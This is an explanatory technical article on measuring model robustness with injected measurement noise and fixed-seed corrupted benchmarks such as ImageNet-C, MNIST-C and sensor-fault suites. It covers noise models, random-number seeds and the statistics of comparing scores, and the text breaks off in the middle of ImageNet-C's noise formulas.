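# Evaluating models under injected measurement noise: fixed-seed corrupted benchmarks and what they show about robustness

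## Measurement noise, corrupted test sets and robustness

Many machine-learning models take measurements as input, such as the pixel values of a camera, the temperatures and pressures of a chemical plant, or the pulse signal of a wristband. Every instrument makes errors, and some fail outright, so anyone relying on such a model needs to know how much these faults worsen its output. Recordings of real faults rarely include the values a working instrument would have shown, so researchers usually simulate them. They alter the test inputs of a standard dataset by a set rule and compare the model's error before and after. Most also fix the random number generator's seed so that every model receives the same altered inputs.

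A corrupted benchmark is an altered copy of a test set. The first widely used ones were for image recognition, and researchers who work on industrial sensors have since built their own. All of them measure how a model responds to errors defined by a formula. Interpreting the results requires asking how much they depend on that formula and how well they apply to a real instrument.

### Readings and errors

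The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) keeps the international vocabulary of measurement. The entry JCGM's *measurement error* defines the error as the measured value minus a reference value. Turned round, a reading is the true value plus an error:

yₜ = xₜ + eₜ

Here xₜ is the true value at time t (or at pixel t), yₜ is the recorded value and eₜ is the error. In ordinary measurement, the true value is unknown, so the error is unknown too, as NIST (1994), the US standards institute, points out. In calibration, however, a technician can find the error by comparing the instrument with a standard whose own uncertainty is negligible.

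Machine-learning researchers tend to call all of eₜ measurement noise, but metrologists divide it into random and systematic error. JCGM defines random error as the part that varies unpredictably across repeated measurements, and its long-run average is generally assumed to be zero. Systematic error stays constant or varies predictably. JCGM adds that a correction can compensate for systematic error once its size is known, but a model that receives only the readings has no such correction.

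An evaluator who adds errors by computer knows their exact values, but the clean data, meaning the benchmark data as published, may already contain real noise. If a published recording carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the evaluator adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the variances add, and the total standard deviation is √(0.25 + 1), or about 1.12. The evaluator would record a rise from 0 to 1, but the noise relative to the true values rose from 0.5 to 1.12.

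### Noise models

A noise model describes how recorded values differ from true ones. It specifies the distribution and size of the errors and how they depend on the signal, time and channel (the stream of readings from one sensor, where a dataset has several). A realization is one set of random values drawn from a noise model. Eight noise models cover most of the noise used in the benchmarks.

| Noise model | Rule | Typical cause |
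|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian | yₜ = xₜ + εₜ, with each εₜ drawn afresh from N(0, σ²) | electronic noise |
| Shot noise | yₜ = Nₜ / λ, with Nₜ drawn from Poisson(λxₜ) | counting photons or particles |
| Impulse | yₜ = xₜ with probability 1 − p, otherwise an extreme value | decoding errors, defective pixels |
| Constant offset | yₜ = xₜ + b | wrong zero point |
| Linear drift | yₜ = xₜ + d·t / (T − 1), for t = 0, …, T − 1 | slow change in the instrument |
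| Gain error | yₜ = g·xₜ | wrong scale factor |
| Stuck value | yₜ = xₐ₋₁ for t = a, …, b | frozen sensor |
| Missing data | no yₜ for t = a, …, b; a filling rule supplies one | lost connection, maintenance |

Shot noise is the standard example of an error that depends on the signal. The standard deviation of a photon count is the square root of its mean, so a pixel that receives 100 photons on average is typically off by 10, or 10%, and a pixel that receives 10,000 is off by 100, or 1%. Bright regions therefore have larger absolute errors but smaller relative errors, a pattern that Gaussian noise of constant width cannot reproduce.

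The lower five rows describe sensor faults, malfunctions that distort readings in a structured way. Two recent benchmarks define them formally. In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) test models that estimate a hard-to-measure quantity from other sensors. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) test models that predict the future of a sensor stream. Windmann and colleagues use "Drift" for a constant offset, which Brandt and colleagues call "Bias". In its entry for *instrumental drift*, the JCGM reserves the word for a change over time that comes from the instrument itself. To freeze a sensor, Brandt and colleagues set the channel to a chosen constant, while Windmann and colleagues hold it at its last valid reading, which is harder to notice.

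Both benchmarks apply gain errors after standardizing each channel (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation), whereas a real gain error multiplies the raw reading. For a pressure sensor with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, a real gain error of 10% turns a reading of 100 into 110, a shift of two standard deviations. In the benchmarks, the same reading is first standardized to 0, so multiplying it by 1.1 has no effect. In general, a real gain factor g on a channel with mean μ and standard deviation σ is equivalent to the benchmark's gain error plus an offset of (g − 1)μ/σ on the standardized scale. For a sensor whose readings are far from zero, this missing offset can be the larger part of the error.

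The error of a stuck channel is xₐ₋₁ − xₜ, so its size depends on how far the signal moves while the channel is frozen, and it is zero if the signal stays constant. With missing data, the error depends on how the gaps are filled. Windmann and colleagues repeat the last valid value across all channels and don't indicate the gap to the model, so the model receives the same input as if every sensor had frozen at once.

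### Why the form matters at equal size

Suppose a model averages 24 hourly temperature readings. If each reading carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 degree, the errors partly cancel, and the average is typically off by about 1/√24, or 0.2 degrees. If the thermometer instead reads 1 degree too high all day, the typical error in a single reading is the same size, but the average is off by 1 degree, and more readings would not help.

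Most real noise lies somewhere between these two cases, because neighbouring readings share part of their error. The square-root rule holds only for uncorrelated readings, and a conference abstract on the subject, *Autocorrelated processes in metrology with examples from ISO and JCGM documents* (2021), notes that fast sampling often breaks the condition. The usual repair is to replace the number of readings N by an effective number. *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025), which deals with fluid simulations, gives it as

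N_eff = N / [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/N) ρₖ], summed over k from 1 to N − 1

where ρₖ is the correlation between readings k steps apart. Let neighbours correlate at 0.9 and let the correlation fade geometrically, so that ρₖ = 0.9ᵏ. The powers of 0.9 add up to 9, which makes the denominator roughly 19; the factor (1 − k/N) trims it to 18.8 for N = 1,000. A thousand readings then carry the information of about 53, and the error of their average is 0.14 instead of 0.03. The 24 temperature readings fare worse. They are worth about two independent ones, and their average is off by 0.7.

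Estimating such correlations takes long recordings. *AGB Atmospheres in Binary Environments*, a 2026 paper on simulated stars, uses the same correction and treats the result as unreliable when the series is shorter than 50 times the denominator, which it calls the autocorrelation time. In the example above, that is about 950 readings. If a benchmark cuts its data into short windows, no single window is long enough to estimate the correlation of the noise.

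The effective number is also specific to the plain average. *Direct comparisons of European primary and secondary frequency standards via satellite techniques* (2019) warns that it can mislead when the readings have unequal weights, and a neural network seldom weights its inputs equally. Some models respond mainly to differences between neighbouring readings, and for them the ranking of errors by harm is nearly reversed. Every error in the following table has a root-mean-square size of 1 over 24 readings.

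| Error | Typical error in the average | Typical error in the difference between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian | 0.20 | 1.41 |
| Gaussian, neighbours correlated at 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Linear drift from 0 to 1.71 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| Constant offset | 1.00 | 0 |
| One spike of 4.90 | 0.20 | 4.90 next to the spike, otherwise 0 |

Which type of noise is hardest depends on the model being tested. A model built on averages and a model built on differences can switch rank when the evaluator replaces Gaussian noise with an offset of the same size. This matters in practice because Gaussian noise is the easiest to add. Brandt and colleagues observe that sensor failures are rarely as simple as Gaussian noise or a complete dropout. They are often structured and correlated in time, and the wrong values can stay within the physically valid range.

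### From clean data to a score

A corruption is a defined change to the data that imitates a measurement problem and that its designer chooses without looking at the model under test. To score a model, the evaluator applies the corruption to clean data at some severity, drawing the random values from an evaluation seed, then runs the frozen model on the result and computes its error. Mu and Gilmer (2019) give a small example of each step in *MNIST-C*, where the clean data are the test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

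They began with 31 candidate corruptions and kept 15, including shot noise, impulse noise, motion blur and fog. They wanted corruptions that a camera or its surroundings could plausibly produce, and they dropped those that hurt models in much the same way as another on the list. They then tuned the severity of each corruption until convolutional networks (the usual image models of the time) made mistakes but people could still recognise the digit. The suite is therefore independent of the particular model under test but not of its family, because a corruption that convolutional networks handled well was unlikely to be included.

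Severity scales are conventions that differ between benchmarks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the strongest constant offset is 3 standard deviations of the channel in Brandt and colleagues' benchmark but only 0.75 in Windmann and colleagues'. A model that "survives full severity" has therefore handled an offset four times as large in the first benchmark as in the second.

The evaluation seed, which differs from any seed used in training, determines the noise realization. Mu and Gilmer released the corrupted images themselves as static files, so later users do not need to run the generator.

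A frozen model's weights do not change during the test, and ideally nobody has used the corrupted data to choose the model. Windmann and colleagues select models on clean validation data only. They also leave the forecasting targets untouched, so any rise in error comes from the altered input. Noise in the targets or labels is a separate problem. In the MNIST-C study, fine-tuning a network on one corruption brought its accuracy on that corruption back to about 99%, and fine-tuning on all 31 candidate corruptions gave 98.0% on average. Mu and Gilmer conclude that such scores would dramatically overestimate robustness.

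The last step is to score each model by its degradation, which is its error rate on corrupted data divided by its error rate on clean data. The plain network classified 99.22% of the clean images and 91.21% of the corrupted ones correctly, so its error rate rose from 0.78% to 8.79%, a degradation of about 11. Degradation should be reported with the absolute error rates, because a model with higher degradation can still make fewer mistakes on corrupted data. For example, a model whose error rate rises from 1% to 6% has a degradation of 6, while one whose error rate rises from 2% to 8% has a degradation of 4 but makes more mistakes under corruption.

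### Corruption robustness, adversarial robustness and distribution shift

Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, call robustness an overloaded term. Authors use it for plain accuracy on held-out data, for performance on altered inputs, for transfer to new domains and for resistance to attack. Corruption robustness has a narrower meaning, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put as an expected value:

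R(f) = E[ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

P is the probability that the classifier f gives the right label y to the corrupted input c(x), for examples (x, y) drawn from the data distribution. The expectation E averages this probability over corruptions c drawn from a set C. For a model that predicts numbers, expected error replaces the probability.

The result depends on which corruptions C contains and how they are weighted. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions* (2021), the average is over the real-world distribution of corruptions, which nobody has. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, acknowledge that we cannot be certain how often corruptions occur, and describe the usual substitute, an unweighted average of accuracy over all the corruption sets. They also allow C to include corruptions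 chosen for their difficulty or for theoretical reasons. The weights can change which model scores higher. Suppose model A classifies 90% of noisy images and 60% of foggy ones correctly, while model B classifies 80% of each correctly. With equal weights, B scores 80% and A scores 75%. If noise is four times as common as fog and the weights reflect that, A scores 84% and B still scores 80%.

Adversarial robustness measures the worst case instead of the average. Hendrycks and Dietterich define it as the lowest probability of a correct classification, P( f(x + δ) = y ), over all changes δ whose size is below a small bound b. An attacker chooses δ to make the classifier fail, but the noise from a worn sensor does not depend on the classifier. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that measuring adversarial robustness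 exactly requires solving an NP-hard problem (one with no known efficient method) for every test example, whereas measuring corruption robustness only requires running the model on altered data.

Resistance to small worst-case changes is poor evidence of how a model will handle sensor noise. Ford and colleagues argue that researchers in adversarial and corruption robustness are working on essentially the same problem, and they found that adversarial training, which trains a model on such worst-case changes, improved many kinds of corruption robustness. However, it made performance on fog and low contrast significantly worse. On MNIST-C the results were worse almost throughout, and three adversarially trained networks made 2.1 to 2.4 times as many errors as the plain one. On brightened images, one of them fell to 10.36% accuracy, about chance level for ten digits, while the plain network kept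 97.32%. Mu and Gilmer point to earlier work on one such network, which had learned to threshold pixels at half brightness. Small changes cannot push a nearly black pixel across that threshold, but brightening the whole image plausibly can.

Natural distribution shift is harder to separate from corruption. Drenkow and colleagues propose a test based on how the data arise. Take a system that reads street signs in one country. Snow on the lens is rare there but possible, so a snowy image is an improbable sample from the same distribution, and they count it as a corruption. Moving the system to a country with different signs changes the distribution itself. The distinction depends on the process assumed to generate the data. If that process rules out corrupted images, a corrupted test set is itself a distribution shift, and Mu and Gilmer call theirs out-of-distribution. The distinction is clearer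 for sensor streams, where a faulty thermometer gives wrong readings of an unchanged room, whereas a broken heater changes the room's temperature and the thermometer still measures it correctly.

### Three claims a score may have to support

People use the same score to back claims of very different reach.

The narrowest claim is that one model did better than another on the benchmark's files. If the files and models are fixed, anyone can recompute the scores, so only the choice of metric is open to dispute.

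The claim that a model tolerates a type of noise covers every random draw of that noise and examples outside the test set, so results on one set of corrupted files can support it only with statistics. An accuracy of about 91% on 10,000 independent images has a standard error of roughly 0.3 percentage points. If one model leads another by 0.1 points, it did better on those files, but it may not handle the noise better in general.

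The claim that a model will tolerate real noise depends on proxy validity, the degree to which results on synthetic corruptions predict results under real ones. Adding seeds or test images cannot establish it, because they all come from the same formula. Results on MNIST-C give reason for caution, because robustness transferred poorly on average even between synthetic corruptions. Mu and Gilmer fine-tuned their network on 30 of the 31 corruptions and tested it on the one left out. Averaged over all such trials, accuracy on the unseen corruption rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%. Individual results varied widely, with accuracy rising from 56% to 87% on shifted digits and falling from 91% to 75% on images with an inverted stripe. This was one small network on simple images, but given these results, one should not assume that training on synthetic corruptions helps more with a worn sensor.

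Windmann and colleagues write that high degradation on their benchmark reveals sensitivity to the defined corruption, while low degradation supports robustness only within the scenarios tested. High degradation predicts problems in the plant only if the fault occurs there at roughly the tested strength. They propose checking the model against recorded fault episodes from the system that will use it, and seeing whether simulated and recorded faults rank the candidate models in the same order.

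## What a fixed random seed holds constant

A fixed evaluation seed makes one draw of the noise repeatable, so every model can be tested on the same corrupted data. It does not show whether another draw would have led to the same conclusion. The answer depends largely on whether the benchmark draws random values separately for each item or once for the whole dataset.

### From a seed to a sequence of numbers

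Most software gets its random numbers from a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm that computes each number from an internal state and then updates the state by a fixed rule. The software builds the starting state from a short number called the seed. The same seed, software and series of calls therefore give the same sequence.

However, the seed alone does not determine the sequence. The Mersenne Twister, a widely used generator, has a state of 624 integers and an index, and libraries differ in how they expand a seed into that state. In *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness*, Bertrand, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) gave the seed 42 to four Python interfaces that use this generator. They then copied the full state of the original 1998 algorithm into the interfaces and repeated the test.

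| Interface | First number from seed 42 | First number from the copied state |
|---|---|---|
| Python's own random module | 0.63943 | 0.37454 |
| NumPy, older interface | 0.37454 | 0.37454 |
| NumPy, newer interface | 0.54199 | 0.37454 |
| PyTorch, on the processor | 0.88227 | 0.88227 |

PyTorch produces different random numbers even when the generator's state is copied into it, because it converts the generator's integers to fractions in its own way. A paper must report the library and its version, along with the seed, to specify its noise.

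### Stored files and regenerated files

Benchmark designers can publish the corrupted data itself, or publish the code and seed and let each user regenerate it. MNIST-C and ImageNet-C, a corrupted copy of ImageNet's test photographs, were released as files. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, offers a version of ImageNet-C in which the user supplies the original photographs and the code corrupts them, with the randomness fixed "so that regeneration is deterministic". The user downloads about 2 megabytes instead of 95 altered copies of 50,000 images, one copy for each of 19 corruptions at five severities.

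The version history of that dataset also shows the weakness of regenerating the images. Version 3.1.0 corrected the order of cropping and resizing and the encoding of the files. Such a fix changes the images even when the seed stays the same, so scores from before and after it are not directly comparable.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) treat accuracy on stored corrupted images as deterministic in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, because stored files need no random draws at test time. Some graphics-processor operations vary slightly between runs, but they report that this does not affect the accuracy. However, changing the versions of PyTorch and its image library moved one model's accuracy on 5,000 clean ImageNet photographs by up to 0.16 percentage points, or eight images. They suspect the resizing step caused the difference, and they kept both versions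 constant.

Stored files contain only one realization of the noise, which anyone can study in advance, whereas code can generate as many as the evaluator wants. A designer can release both, with one standard set of files for the leaderboard and the code for generating further realizations. A checksum lets users confirm that their copy of the code reproduces the standard set.

### What breaks regeneration

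**Library versions.** From 2008, NumPy, Python's standard numerical library, promised that a seed would give the same random numbers in every later version. In *NEP 19*, Kern (2018) proposed ending the promise because it kept out faster algorithms and never secured exact reproduction, since programs also do other calculations whose results can change. NumPy's *Compatibility policy* now guarantees identical numbers only for the same generator, seed and calls on the same build, environment and machine. The newer interface draws Gaussian noise by a different method and cannot reproduce the old values exactly, according to NumPy's *What's new or different*. The older interface remains available but is frozen, without even bug fixes, so an old benchmark's code should keep calling it. For exact reproduction, Kern recommends fixing the version of all software involved, possibly down to the operating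 system.

When all noise comes from one sequence, the noise on an item depends on how many numbers the program drew before it. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) notes that initializing a model, shuffling data and flipping an image all advance the generator. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) gives an example from epidemic simulation in which a placebo vaccine has no effect, but the program draws one extra number per recipient to check whether it worked. Every later event then receives a different number, and the simulated epidemic changes. Shot noise can cause the same problem in a corrupted test set because some sampling methods use more or fewer random numbers depending on the mean. A small change to one image can then alter the noise on all the images after it.

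Evaluators usually process images in batches, and on a graphics processor the batch size can change the noise. Bertrand and colleagues explain that each random value PyTorch generates there depends on the number of calls so far and on the value's position within the current call. If a program draws five values and then three, the last three have positions 1 to 3 in the second call. If it draws all eight at once, those three have positions 6 to 8 in the first call and come out different. Two laboratories with the same code and seed can therefore end up with different test sets if they choose different batch sizes to fit their memory.

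**Parallel workers.** Programs often use several workers to load data in parallel, and the order in which they finish can vary. In *Optimizing High-Throughput Distributed Data Pipelines for Reproducible Deep Learning at Scale* (2026), workers added data to a shared queue as they finished, so identical training runs received the data in different orders. Mean average precision, a ranking score, varied by about 0.5% between runs. Fixed scheduling, together with other measures to stabilize training, reduced the variation to about 0.13%. These figures are for training, but if such workers drew noise from a shared random sequence, the noise would also be applied to different items from run to run.

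JPEG compression is lossy, so saving a noisy image as a JPEG alters the noise. Ford and colleagues measured this effect in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* by comparing the released ImageNet-C files with the same corruptions applied in memory.

| Corruption | Network | Accuracy in memory | Accuracy on JPEG files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, all severities | standard | 40.3% | 36.6% |
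| Gaussian noise, all severities | trained on Gaussian noise | 67.5% | 40.3% |
| Fog, mildest severity | standard | 67.3% | 61.3% |
| Fog, mildest severity | trained on Gaussian noise | 65.1% | 62.9% |

Compression cut the noise-trained network's lead on Gaussian noise from 27.2 points to 3.7, and on mild fog it reversed the ranking of the two networks. Changing the seed could not have nearly as large an effect on so many images. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore treats the in-memory and on-disk versions of a corruption as separate tests, though saving the images in lossless files avoids the problem.

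### The same noise on every item

A common programming error is to set the seed inside the function that corrupts each image, in an effort to make the noise repeatable. Every call then starts from the same random state, so all images of the same size receive the same noise pattern. Looking at one image will not expose the mistake, because its noise still has the right distribution. Comparing two images will expose it if the clean version of each is subtracted from its corrupted version, because the two differences match apart from rounding and clipping.

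If every image gets the same noise pattern, a test set of 10,000 images contains one draw of the noise instead of 10,000. The test also becomes easier to beat, since anyone can estimate the shared pattern by averaging many of the corrupted images and then subtract it. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an early version of the ImageNet-C paper, avoids this by specifying that each image gets its own fog cloud.

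Parallel hardware can produce a milder form of the error. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) describes a case in the published training code of I-JEPA, an image model that learns by predicting hidden parts of a picture. The code set the seed to 0 on every graphics processor, so they all generated the same masks. The paper fixed this by computing a separate seed each time an image was presented, using the global seed, the image's index and the training pass number.

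Buffalo and colleagues generalize this remedy. They make each random number a function of the base seed and a permanent identifier of the event that needs it:

U = g(seed, event identifier)

They recommend counter-based generators, which can compute any number in a sequence without computing the earlier ones. For a corrupted benchmark, the identifier could consist of the item's name, the corruption and the channel. Item order, batch size and the number of workers then don't affect the noise, as long as the code draws each item's noise separately.

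If the function adds the seed to the item's index, item 1 under seed 0 gets the same noise as item 0 under seed 1, so the realizations for the two seeds contain almost the same patterns, shifted by one item. Hashing the seed and index together prevents this. For Gaussian noise, leaving the severity out of the identifier is useful because each item then keeps the same pattern at every severity, and only the pattern's amplitude changes.

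### How shared noise sharpens a comparison

Let A and B be the measured accuracies of two models, and let a and b be their deviations from the values expected over all possible tests. The variance of the difference is the average of (a − b)². Multiplying out gives the average of a², plus the average of b², minus twice the average of ab:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

If each model has its own test data, the covariance between their scores is zero. If both are tested on the same data, a hard set of items lowers both scores, so the covariance is positive and the estimated difference between the models is more precise. Simulation researchers call the deliberate reuse of random inputs for this purpose common random numbers.

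Suppose one model scores 70% and another 71%, each on a separate sample of 10,000 items. The variances of the two scores are 0.70 × 0.30 / 10,000 and 0.71 × 0.29 / 10,000. The standard error of the difference is the square root of their sum, 0.00645, or about 0.65 percentage points. The 1-point lead is only about one and a half standard errors, so it could easily be luck.

If both models instead answer the same 10,000 items, there might be 600 that only one of them gets right. The second model leads by 100, so it must be right on 350 of these and the first on 250. Each item scores +1 if only the second model is right, −1 if only the first is, and 0 otherwise. The mean score is 0.01 and the mean square is 0.06, so the variance per item is 0.06 − 0.0001 = 0.0599. Dividing by 10,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.24 points, so the one-point lead is about four standard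 errors. With separate samples, the evaluator would need about 69,000 items for each model to reach the same precision.

*Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), a paper on shrinking benchmarks to fewer items, separates the two kinds of luck. It represents the error in model m's score as

Eₘ = s (√ρ · G + √(1 − ρ) · Zₘ)

Here s is the standard deviation of the error and ρ is the correlation between models. G is a random factor common to all models, which reflects whether the chosen items are hard or easy, and Zₘ is a random factor specific to model m. Subtracting one model's error from another's removes G and leaves a variance of 2s²(1 − ρ), compared with 2s² when the models are evaluated on separate samples. In the worked example ρ is about 0.86, so about 14% of the variance remains.

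Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, compared learned tax policies with and without a basic income in a simulated economy, using 22 shared seeds, and found correlations between 0.68 and 0.99. For one training objective, the estimated change in a measure of wealth inequality was −0.039, with a 95% interval of −0.052 to −0.027 in the paired analysis and −0.097 to 0.018 in the unpaired one. Each seed there governed an entire training run, so the correlations are weak evidence about noisy test data, but the same arithmetic applies. Sharma also notes that pairing gains nothing when the correlation is zero and does harm when it is negative.

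### Pairing the items and pairing the noise

Two models can share test items without sharing noise, for example when two laboratories corrupt the same photographs with different seeds. Part of the gain survives, because some photographs are hard under any draw. Write pA(i) and pB(i) for the probabilities, over all noise draws, that models A and B classify item i correctly. When the noise is independent between items, the covariance of their answers has two parts:

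Cov = Cov over items of (pA, pB) + average over items of the covariance due to noise

Sharing the items reduces the standard error, and sharing the noise as well reduces it further. Suppose the two models in the example would disagree on 1,000 items, instead of 600, if each had its own noise. Sharing the items would then have reduced the standard error from 0.65 to 0.32 points, and sharing the noise would have reduced it from 0.32 to 0.24. The reduction from sharing the noise is negligible if the noise is so weak that each model gets most images either always right or always wrong.

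Models receive the same noise only if the evaluator adds it before any model-specific processing. Croce and colleagues allow models on their ImageNet leaderboard to use different resolutions and cropping. If an evaluator added noise after resizing and cropping, the same seed would produce noise arrays of different shapes, and the models would no longer receive the same errors in the same places.

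### What one seed leaves unknown

Some corruptions involve a random choice that affects the whole dataset, such as which sensor fails or how large a constant offset is. A larger test set does not average out the luck of that choice. Let the model's error on item i be

eᵢ = μ + u + vᵢ

where μ is the expected error, u is the effect of the draw shared by the whole dataset, with variance τ², and vᵢ is the effect of the item's own draw, with variance σ². The average over N items is μ + u plus the average of the vᵢ. If the item draws are independent, its variance is

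Var = τ² + σ²/N

Averaging over K independent evaluation seeds divides this variance by K. For τ = 0.2 and σ = 1, the standard deviations are as follows.

| Items N | One seed | Ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.224 | 0.071 |
| 10,000 | 0.200 | 0.063 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.200 | 0.063 |

Ten seeds on 100 items require 1,000 predictions and give a more precise result than one seed on a million items, when the test items are held fixed and only the noise varies. Extra seeds do not reduce uncertainty about how a model would perform on other items.

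Pixel noise on photographs is a favourable case because each image has its own draw and τ is zero. The variance of a right-or-wrong answer is at most 0.25, so on 50,000 images the standard deviation in a model's accuracy due to the choice of seed is at most 0.22 percentage points. One realization is enough to separate models that differ by several points. Sensor streams are less favourable, even without a shared fault. If the evaluator adds noise to a long recording and then cuts it into overlapping windows, neighbouring windows share much of their noise, so the number of independent items is well below the number of windows.

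Suppose one of a model's ten sensors fails, with each equally likely to be the one. The model's error is 2.0 if sensor 3 fails and 1.1 if any other sensor fails, so the expected error is 1.19. A benchmark that uses its seed to pick one failing sensor for the whole test set will report either 1.1 or 2.0, however many readings it contains. Even with five seeds, there is a 59% chance that none of them picks sensor 3. If the benchmark instead picks a sensor separately for each of 10,000 independent windows, the score will be within about 0.01 of 1.19. With only ten possibilities, it is best to test all of them and report each result.

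Sharing the draw between models does not always make the comparison more precise. Suppose a second model behaves the same way but depends on sensor 7. A seed that hurts one model does not affect the other, so the correlation between their results is slightly negative, about −0.11. The standard deviation of the difference is 0.40 with a shared draw and 0.38 with separate ones. Sharma warns of this case, where pairing makes the comparison less precise.

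Reseeding before every item has the same effect as a shared draw. It moves the noise from the second term of the variance to the first, so the test set has the precision of a single noise pattern even though it appears to average over thousands.

### Tuning to a known realization

Once the corrupted files are public, developers can test many versions of a model on them and keep the one that scores highest, but part of its lead will be luck. In the earlier example, the part of the sampling error specific to each model has a standard deviation of about 0.17 points. The highest-scoring of 20 equally good models would therefore score, on average, about 0.3 points above its true level by chance.

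A new evaluation seed removes only the part of this luck that came from the noise. The photographs stay the same, so a model selected for doing well on them keeps that advantage. A new seed also doesn't help against training on the benchmark's noise formula, since fresh draws come from the formula the model has already learned. Windmann and colleagues' rule of selecting models on clean validation data addresses both problems if developers follow it.

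Developers can also adapt their models to a fixed set of adversarial attacks. Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, on every model on their leaderboard, and they reduce this risk by inviting outsiders to submit attacks designed for a particular model. An organizer of a noise benchmark can similarly keep one evaluation seed secret until submissions close. Publishing a hash of that seed in advance would prove that the organizer did not choose it after seeing the results.

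### When to use several evaluation seeds

One noise realization is enough for a claim about the published files. A claim about the noise model requires several if a random choice affects the whole dataset, if there are few independent items, if the result depends on rare large errors such as spikes, or if the models' scores are close. A short pilot can settle doubtful cases. If scores from a handful of seeds vary by about σ/√N, the shared variance is small and more seeds will add little.

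The report should give the difference between the models for each seed, since averaging each model's scores separately hides the pairing. Suppose five seeds give leads of 1.2, 0.8, 1.1, −0.1 and 1.0 points. The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.52, so the standard error is 0.52/√5, or 0.23. With five values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78, so the interval runs from about 0.15 to 1.45. Treating five runs on 10,000 items as 50,000 independent items would be wrong, because every run uses the same items.

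A seed count is hard to interpret unless the report also states what the seeds control. Croce and colleagues repeated their evaluation with four seeds on four models and found standard deviations between 0.000 and 0.018 points. Those seeds controlled the starting points and random search of AutoAttack, so the result shows that the attack is stable, but not how much corruption scores would change with new noise. *SwordBench* (2026) evaluates image models on ImageNet-C's Gaussian and shot noise across five seeds. If the noisy images were stored files, changing the seed would leave the noise unchanged and vary only the other random steps.

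### Training seeds

A training seed controls a model's initial weights, the order of its training data and any random changes to that data. Varying it shows whether the training method reliably produces a robust model, while varying the evaluation seed shows whether one trained model copes with another draw of the noise. Training three models with different seeds and testing them all on one set of corrupted files measures only the variation from training, though readers may assume the error bars also include variation from the noise.

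Training seeds can affect results considerably. Bertrand and colleagues cite an experiment by David Picard in which changing only the seed moved accuracy by almost 2% in the worst case. Training takes a lot of compute, so current practice is to try only a few seeds. *Do Generative Metrics Predict YOLO Performance?* (Marian, Kang and Buddery, 2026) trained object detectors on many mixtures of real and synthetic images, using seed 0 throughout and repeating selected comparisons with three seeds. *Match One, Learn with Graph* (2026), another object detection paper, reports a main run with seed 0 and repeats with 42 and 1027. Each parallel process adds its own number to the base seed, so spacing the base seeds widely avoids overlap. On eight processors, base seeds 0 and 1 would have shared seven process seeds.

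Keeping the two kinds of seed separate requires some care in the code. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used separate seeds for separate sources of randomness, and its reproducibility tests uncovered many bugs. It also describes 200 training runs with every seed fixed, which measured the variation that seeds do not control. *An approach based on class activation maps* (2025) orders its 90,000 images with one stable seed, so every method receives them in the same order, and uses different seeds for the models' starting weights. In their sensor-fault tests, Windmann and colleagues train models and search for model settings with three seeds, and draw a new severity and new random values for each test window under each fault.

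If the budget allows, an evaluator can test every trained model on every noise realization. Three training seeds and five evaluation seeds give 15 scores, but these are not independent because they come from only three trained models. The evaluator can estimate uncertainty about the training method by averaging each model's scores over the five realizations and then comparing the three averages. Comparing the five scores within each model shows how much the noise draw contributes to the variation.

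## ImageNet-C: noise added to a standard image test set

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich made ImageNet-C by corrupting its 50,000 validation images, and described it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Researchers copied its design for many later corrupted test sets. The history of ImageNet-C shows how a model's score can rise because the model has trained on something close to the test noise.

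### The corruptions and the training rule

ImageNet-C contains 15 corruptions in four groups.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each of the 15 corruptions comes at five severities, which makes 75 altered copies of the validation set. Only the noise group imitates random errors in a camera's sensor and electronics, so measurement noise in the narrow sense makes up a fifth of the overall score.

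Hendrycks and Dietterich ask developers not to train on these corruptions, for the same reason as with MNIST-C, and to say so if they do. They supply four extra corruptions for tuning (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation), which bring the total to 19, the number in TensorFlow's version. They allow training with other distortions, such as uniform noise.

That exception is generous because uniform noise affects a network in nearly the same way as Gaussian noise, so a developer could obey the rule and still train on a near copy of a test corruption. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) measured how much noise it took to make a standard network misclassify a typical image. The threshold was 39.0 for Gaussian noise and 39.1 for uniform noise. Training on Gaussian noise alone raised the thresholds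 to 74.8 and 74.9.

### What the severities mean

The code first scales every pixel value x to lie between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness). It then treats each colour channel of each pixel separately. *ConwayNet* (2026), a paper on a new network design, writes out the three noise formulas:

- Gaussian: y = clip(x + ε), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²)
- Shot: y = clip(k / c), with k drawn from Poisson(cx)
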